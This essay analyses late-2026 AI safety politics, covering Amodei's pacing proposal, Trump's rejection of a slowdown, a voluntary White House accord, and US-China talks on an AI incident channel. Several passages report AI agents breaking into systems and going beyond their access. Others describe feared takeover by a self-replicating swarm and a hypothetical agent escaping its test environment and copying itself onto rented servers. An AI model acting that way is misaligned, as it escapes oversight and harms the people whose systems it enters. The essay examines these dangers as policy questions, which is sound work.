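On September 8, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. In a second post, Coxon said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives chose calmer words for the press. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading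 AI companies also signed a statement asking for the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, as Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*.

The warnings reached the president five days after Coxon resigned, and China had almost nothing to do with their spread. The agents belonged to an American company, and the race that frightened Coxon was between two American companies. This counts against the strongest version of the urgency view, that officials will listen to a warning about loss of control only if it also involves a foreign rival.

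### A slowdown at home and a chip ban abroad

Dario Amodei, whose company Coxon had just left, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on September 12, arguing that companies had to increase AI's capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He also feared that this process, recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

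His other reason was the July break-in. It hurt nobody and did minimal damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

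Under Amodei's definition of pacing, companies would keep training models but spend long enough on each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to learn much from, and he compared safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He said an extra year or two with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

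His plan had three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination might be illegal. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard such agreements are to verify.

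In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes him as expecting these measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. The newspaper's reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay.

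In June, Goldstein had criticised Anthropic for discussing a slowdown without using the word "China". Amodei did discuss China in September, asking for its cooperation in a global slowdown while also asking Washington to hold it back. The two requests are consistent if one accepts his earlier argument about America's lead, since a slowdown would use up some of that lead and chip controls would replace it. From Beijing, however, the plan looks like one in which American companies slow down by choice while Washington forces Chinese companies to do so.

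### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Amodei's competitors were surprisingly supportive. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, publicly agreed with him within a day. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. But they were agreeing to a principle, and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out on September 15 that the industry still had no standard for what counted as pacing. It could mean limiting how capable a company's models became, how much computing power it spent on research, or how it divided its resources between running current models and building new ones. Leicht had seen little serious engagement with Amodei's ideas from the other companies.

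On September 13, a reporter at Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said "we can put guardrails" but didn't name any, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

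Trump's answer is awkward for people like Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who hoped a lead over China could be used to take more time on safety. Trump knew that America was ahead, and he wanted to protect that lead by continuing at full speed. He may not have known how large the lead was, but nothing in his answer suggests that a larger one would have changed his mind.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, responded on X the same day. He wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he supported their decision to be responsible. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he added. He said Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep newer competitors out.

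On September 14 Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. "It's a hoax," Trump said of the alarm about AI. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." According to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*, he blamed both China and his political opponents for spreading it. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

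Huang agreed with Trump but then praised an Anthropic whistleblower, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*. He acknowledged the whistleblower's courage but said the panic was presenting people with a false choice, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

Congressional leaders said something should be done, but Garekar found no firm plans and little will to regulate. Members had suggested ideas ranging from rules to prevent AI-assisted biological or nuclear catastrophes to a ban on superintelligence. They were under growing pressure to act, with midterm elections less than seven weeks away and voters souring on AI and data centres. Ro Khanna was unusual in treating the rivalry with China as a reason to negotiate, and was asking Chinese companies to join the slowdown.

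### Each side suspects the other

China's foreign ministry called the appeals for pacing "fearmongering". On September 14 the Global Times quoted three Chinese experts who criticised Amodei. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called his language about China "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile", and said he was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University saw a commercial motive, since Chinese companies give away models that compete with the ones Anthropic sells. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen and former colleague of Amodei, said that a company that persuades people AI will decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value.

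Stan reported that China's commerce ministry also responded to the essay, calling it further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". That report may be mistaken, because according to the Global Times the ministry spoke days before the essay appeared and was denying American accusations that Chinese companies had illicitly trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

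On the same day, Beijing's supporters called the essay an American attempt to contain China, and Trump told an audience in Los Angeles that China was helping to spread the alarm. These accusations can't both be right, but because of the rivalry, each side could treat a warning about AI as a move by its opponent and avoid discussing whether the warning was true.

Beijing had much better grounds for suspicion than Trump did, because Amodei had openly asked Washington to slow China down. Chinese commentators could cite that request as evidence of a hostile motive, and some Americans made the same criticism. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, and noted that Amodei had just told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

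But the chip request probably wasn't the only reason Beijing refused, since a pause would also have kept Chinese companies in second place. The word "fearmongering" suggests that the ministry also objected to the alarm itself, and it might have done so even if Amodei had never mentioned chips. A fairer test would be an American proposal to slow down that, unlike Amodei's, asked no more of China than of the United States.

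Beijing's position may not last either. Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, thought the response reflected geopolitics and could change once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Even the Global Times article, a long piece about American motives, included a one-clause warning from Liu that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

### The case against the alarm

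People who rejected the alarm had serious arguments, and the best ones don't depend on China. Sacks made the most practical one when he told the companies they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, and it knows its own models better than any regulator. On this view, the law already gives Anthropic a good reason to slow down when a model is dangerous, and nobody has to create a new agency or guess the right speed in advance.

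Liability works less well for the danger Amodei described. A company pays for harm it has done, so a near miss such as the July break-in may cost it very little, even if a slightly more capable system would have caused a disaster. No company can pay more than it is worth. And if people permanently lost control of a very powerful AI, there might be no court left to make anyone pay. Amodei answered in November that safety requires regulation "in addition to" liability (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

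Sacks was right that a company can delay its own model without permission, but companies that agree to slow down together may need permission because competition law restricts such agreements. Leicht noted that some people thought the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. If only one company followed Sacks's advice, it would fall behind competitors that might be less careful.

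The charge of regulatory capture is also plausible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race. The company was preparing to go public, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was talking about a potential market worth $30 trillion. If everyone slows down together, the leader tends to stay ahead. Karpf concluded that the industry should not regulate itself, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks wanted.

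The sceptics disagreed about who would benefit from regulation. Sacks thought it would protect the leading companies, while Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Huang had an interest too, since a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips and Amodei also wanted to stop their sale to China. People's motives are a reason to check what they say, but a warning can be true even if they profit from it. The suspicion of self-interest also fits Coxon badly, because he gave up his job.

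The evidence for an AI takeover was weaker than the evidence that AI agents misbehave. Holding the entire internet against everyone trying to take it back would be much harder than breaking into one company's systems, and the defenders would have AI too. Amodei wrote in November that AI would be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. He presented the six to twelve months as a worry based on how fast AI was improving, which is much weaker evidence than a demonstration. He had once said that a convincing demonstration might persuade even two rival superpowers to slow down, but the break-in, the closest thing to one so far, did not persuade either of them.

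The small amount of damage isn't proof of safety, though. The July agents were limited by their abilities, and those limits were rising quickly. Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so nobody could say in December 2026 whether it was right. A government that waits to find out will have to respond after the fact.

### Whether Trump would have refused anyway

Trump cited China when he dismissed the warning, but China may not have been his reason for dismissing it. He had opposed regulation since his first days back in office, and in June 2026 he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. On the call with Huang, he described data centres as "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years" and said they made states wealthy. With an election coming, he also had a reason to blame Democrats for frightening people.

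In the posts that Garekar quotes, Sacks, another sceptic, argued against Amodei's plan without mentioning China, although he had cited Chinese competition the year before to defend deregulation. Somebody in Trump's circle could evidently reject a slowdown for legal and business reasons alone. Trump would very probably have refused even if he had been unable to talk about China, because the economy, the election and his belief that robots were not about to take over would still have given him reasons to.

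However, the Trump administration had been willing to restrain an American AI company. In June 2026, despite its fear of losing the race to China, it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their safeguards against hacking. The government recognised the danger of people misusing a model to attack computers, whereas Amodei's warning in September was about AI that acts on its own. This suggests that Trump's disbelief in the danger Amodei described mattered more than the rivalry with China did.

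The White House had to use export control law to impose the ban because Congress had passed no law on AI safety. A legal power usually aimed at foreign rivals was therefore the government's only "kill switch" for an American model. This gives some support to the view that measures against China can help control AI, even if officials adopt them for other reasons. But export control law is a clumsy tool for this purpose, and it helps only if the government wants to use it.

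The rivalry still gave Trump a way to reject a slowdown without refuting the case for it. People who know more about AI can dispute his claim about "things that won't happen", but he could answer "Whoever wins AI wins" whether or not the danger was real. He had a chance to hear the case for pacing from Amodei, who wrote it, when they had dinner on September 27. He continued to oppose a slowdown afterwards, arguing that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to Kitson (2026), in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*.

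Critics of race talk can fairly say that they had described this veto, but they can't point to anyone who changed sides because of it. Congress was divided before Trump spoke, and the four executives who had supported Amodei were free to slow down regardless of what the president said about China.

### The accord, and what companies did next

Two days after that dinner, Trump gathered the leaders of the big AI companies at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Outside reviewers would carry out some of the audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The agreement was called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,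 which applied researchers' term for AI that people might be unable to control to a plan for building it faster.

The accord created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Even so, it was surprising from a president who had called the alarm a hoax fifteen days earlier. The accord was a small step on loss of control, because an outside auditor who can examine a company's most advanced models is more likely to notice one that evades oversight. Trump made the same argument about China before and after he accepted the accord. Evidently that argument was compatible with audits that companies agreed to voluntarily, but not with a slowdown.

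In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which fulfilled its most concrete promise. He now proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. He still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build advanced AI first.

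Amodei also answered the China objection more directly than he had in September. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei said that America was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to restrain China, and he backed three bills to tighten chip controls. Trump had concluded from the same lead that America should not slow down. By early December Congress had not enacted a speed limit, compulsory evaluators or any other part of Amodei's framework.

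It is much harder to tell whether any company slowed down. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his framework voluntarily, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also wants to pace its development. But the best American models were still improving quickly at the end of the year, and Anthropic had the top one. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example along the way, and that this encourages others to race too.

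Rapid progress doesn't prove that the companies broke their word, because Amodei said from the start that progress under pacing would "still seem fast". A company is pacing if it chooses to go slower than it could, but outsiders can't tell whether it has made that choice. That is why Amodei put the evaluators first. Until the evaluators publish their findings or the companies agree on what pacing means, outsiders, including Beijing, have to take the companies' word on whether they have slowed down.

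## Whether rivalry language blocks or opens US-China talks on keeping AI under control

Two days after President Trump called the alarm about AI a hoax, his treasury secretary said he was open to discussing AI's "shared risks" with China, as Curi and Caputo reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026). Nine days later, on September 25, the White House announced that the two countries would hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for warning each other about incidents.

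Critics of race talk argue that once the question is who wins, any limit on AI looks like a concession, and each government assumes that the other's safety proposals are meant to keep it behind. The opposite argument is that rivalry gives governments a reason to talk, because they negotiate about dangers with the countries they fear. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials gave a self-interested reason of this kind in July, saying that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Hawks in Congress can accept that reason, but it also gives Chinese negotiators good cause to say as little as possible.

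### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The American delegation included Tarun Chhabra, then at the National Security Council, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

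The Geneva meeting is good evidence that rivalry can block talks, because each side used it to complain about the other. But Beijing was objecting to US chip controls, which were already nineteen months old and which softer speeches would not have removed. The choice of a diplomat responsible for relations with America also suggests that Beijing saw AI as part of that relationship rather than as a technical problem that needed engineers.

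The next result came six months later in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. The two rivals did agree, but the agreement required little of them, because neither country was known to want a machine to decide on a launch. Neither side offered a way to verify the commitment. "Human control" here means that a person decides whether to fire, which is different from being able to stop an AI system that is working against its operators.

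### The 2026 summits

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Detailed discussion seems to have begun only on September 20, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. They also handle trade, and they discussed a channel for AI concerns alongside it, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful". The Chinese side described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

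Putting AI on the trade negotiators' agenda had an advantage, since they already met regularly and had reached agreements before. But they also bargain over tariffs, so they could trade away a safety measure for a concession on soybeans.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two governments' statements after the Washington summit. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two countries would discuss what SI might endanger and what good it might do. The Chinese version describes the same purpose but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and uses "AI" throughout. Both statements put the next exchange in November and mention a channel for incidents.

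The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Beijing's statement didn't use it. The presidents had arranged to discuss AI in general, though someone who saw only the American term might think the talks were about AI that far exceeds human abilities.

Washington limited the dialogue almost at once. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Beijing prefers the kind of global governance he was ruling out. On September 28, a foreign reporter suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the new arrangement looked more like the American approach, which focuses narrowly on safety and alerts. The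 spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States directly (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026).

So China accepted a form of cooperation that it considers second best, eleven days after Trump accused it of helping to spread the alarm. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that hostile language makes agreement impossible, but it fits the weaker claim that rivalry limits what the two countries can agree on. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the summit he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. For him, the rivalry ruled out limits on American AI but still allowed a telephone line.

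### A warning with no threshold

Suppose an AI agent escapes a company's test environment in Hangzhou and starts copying itself onto rented servers in Virginia. The company has to notice, decide it is serious and tell its own government. A Chinese official then has to decide whether to call Washington. Someone there has to answer, believe the caller and have the authority to get the servers shut down.

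The two governments have explained almost none of this in public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would warrant an alert or what either side should do after one. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

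At the New York talks, the Americans proposed alerts for incidents that count as threats to national security. A threshold that high would probably miss many of the most useful warnings. The July break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have met it, because the agents did so little damage. The same is true of the June incident in which an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. Both were near misses that engineers in other countries could have learned from.

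Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, makes a good case that without reporting, nobody can build up the record of cases needed to see how the risk develops. It wanted the two governments to agree on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side doesn't comply.

The channel also depends on companies reporting incidents to their own governments. Congress has not required American AI developers to report incidents to federal officials. Since late 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though it wrote that rule with hacking and outages in mind.

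### Whether the November round took place

A Chinese negotiator told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two sides would discuss specifics in November. On October 8 a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the two sides would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026)).

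Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on November 10. He said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Chinese public summary had mentioned neither subject. A week later, the governments still had not announced a date.

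Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should coordinate to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", while Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. Xinhua's account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. On November 24, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month, in a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

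There is no public sign that a separate round took place before the month ended, and neither government has published results from one. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The two governments could have arranged a video call about AI, as they did about tariffs. The new US-China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week, as Ng noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

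The Shenzhen meeting may still have produced an agreement on military AI. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and would also address passive loss of control on the battlefield.

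But the evidence for this agreement is much weaker than for the one in Lima. Bessent described it in a television interview, and Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention it. Bessent did not say what counts as a "major" military action. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement, which needs confirmation because neither the interview nor Xinhua's account mentions it.

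Bessent framed the same technology differently for two audiences ten days apart. To the National Committee on US-China Relations, which favours engagement, he spoke of shared risks. On television he said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the spring he had called foreign influence over AI standards the real threat to safety. He evidently saw no contradiction, and told the television interviewer that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Four days before that interview, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

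### What Beijing means by control

Xi's sentence in Shenzhen echoed earlier Chinese statements. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and Chinese officials have since repeated the phrase at international meetings.

The word "control" is as ambiguous in Beijing as in Washington. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". In the same speech he asked for "independent and controllable" chips and software, meaning technology that foreigners could not cut off. Chinese regulators also want chatbots to keep to the Party's line, which is a third kind of control. Counting the word in Chinese speeches would therefore be a poor way to measure how much the speakers worry about an AI that nobody can stop.

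Some Chinese documents explicitly address loss of control. In September 2024, the national committee on cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The public recommendations in the USCC's 2024 and 2025 reports included nothing as direct. Leading Chinese scientists share the concern. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, has signed joint statements with Yoshua Bengio calling for red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval.

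These frameworks are guidance, however. The binding rules, which took effect in 2023, require companies to assess and register chatbots before offering them to the public, and they deal mainly with what the chatbots say. China has a process for holding back a model before release, which the United States largely lacks, but it built that process for censorship. Using it to check whether a model evades oversight would take new tests and people able to run them. Few Chinese companies publish safety results, so outsiders can't tell how much such testing they do in private.

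Chinese commentary on American warnings depends a good deal on who gives them. When Dario Amodei called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls in a September essay, state media looked for a commercial motive. The two presidents then agreed to talk, and a couple of weeks after the essay, Yuyuan Tantian asked which model behaviours count as serious loss of control and insisted that both governments should learn at once if a model escaped. State media follow policy, so this change reflects what the government had decided more than what Chinese readers found persuasive. But it shows that Beijing is willing to discuss the danger when the discussion doesn't include a demand that China stay behind.

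### Is China racing toward AGI?

The Chinese government's published plans suggest that it isn't racing to build AGI. In August 2025 China's cabinet issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential use by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. The policy covers factories, farms, hospitals and public services, and sets no target for AGI. Kyle Chan described this pattern to the House China committee.

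One official statement seems to suggest otherwise. In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". The phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot. Depending on the translation, an American analyst could read the statement as a national ambition to build AGI or as interest in a technology that had been in the news since ChatGPT came out.

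Company statements are much less ambiguous. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. People who run some of the best AI teams in China say they are trying to build AGI. It would be odd to assume that none of them mean it, even though executives have investors and recruits to impress and American ones say the same things.

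Chinese AI companies are short of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch could identify, and China about 15 percent. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. He said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote far more to research.

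China's chip purchases also suggest that its government isn't racing to build superintelligence. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could legally buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. A government that believed superintelligence was two years away and would decide everything would presumably buy every chip it could. Smugglers have meanwhile brought in hundreds of thousands of banned chips, so there is strong demand for them in China. The most likely explanation is that several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI as fast as their hardware allows, while the state is mostly pursuing wider use of AI and independence from American suppliers. A secret state project is possible, but there is little public evidence for one.

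If China's leaders are racing, an American who says so is right, and a long American slowdown without a Chinese one could give China the lead. If they aren't, the most dangerous systems will probably come from American companies competing with each other, and Washington could require months of extra testing without much weakening its position against China. In that case, talk of a US-China race could help cause one, as its critics warn.

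American actions probably matter more to Beijing than American speeches. Chinese officials can see the data centres and chip controls for themselves. If they decided to race, outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing, because the government would need to concentrate scarce chips in one or two companies, and those companies would have reasons to stop giving away their best models.

China could also become a danger without racing. A Chinese company that stays eight months behind American ones will reproduce most of their advances eight months later, including any that make AI hard to control, and may do less testing. The two governments therefore have something to discuss whether or not China is racing.

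### How far the talks have got

| Subject | What the governments have said | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions | Both affirmed human control in 2024 | A way to check |
| Major military action | Bessent says the leaders agreed that a human must be involved | A mention in Xinhua's account; a definition of "major" |
| AI incidents | Both agreed to open a channel | A public threshold, staff and deadlines |
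| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Any published exchange |
| Limits on developing AI | No agreement | Agreed limits and a way to verify them |

American and Chinese presidents now mention human control of AI in their talks, which is a large change. In September 2026 it was near the top of the agenda. Officials on both sides also use the danger as an argument for continuing to talk, but there has been little action. The channel is a start, but it would operate after something had gone wrong, and nothing in the table makes a dangerous system less likely to be built. Abiri argued in his Caixin column that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

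The talks went ahead under an administration that constantly talks about winning, and they survived new chip restrictions announced three days before the presidents met. This counts against the strong form of the crowding-out view. Critics can still argue that the rivalry determined which subjects were open for discussion. Trump agreed to be warned about accidents but, to protect the US lead, refused the measures that might prevent them.

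People who think rivalry creates urgency can point out that Washington proposed the alert channel in national security terms, and that a treasury secretary with a reputation to protect took charge of it. But the rivalry was already intense in 2024, when talks in Geneva produced nothing. The Hugging Face break-in explains at least as well why, by September 2026, the two governments wanted a way to reach each other. A large American lead also hasn't yet brought the Chinese concessions on safety that Anthropic had hoped for.

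The talks fit the third view better, because the governments made progress on the subjects they could describe as shared risks. But Bessent's changes of wording suggest that officials may decide first and then choose how to describe the subject.

On December 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China would support a fairer version of the slowdown. Amodei had said that he opposed a pause by American companies alone, but that everyone should act if the world could agree on one that was truly global, verifiable and included China. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokesperson, did not say whether China would support such a pause. She said that countries should improve their safeguards against loss of control in good time and work through the United Nations (Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制* (2026)). In September the ministry had called the idea fearmongering.
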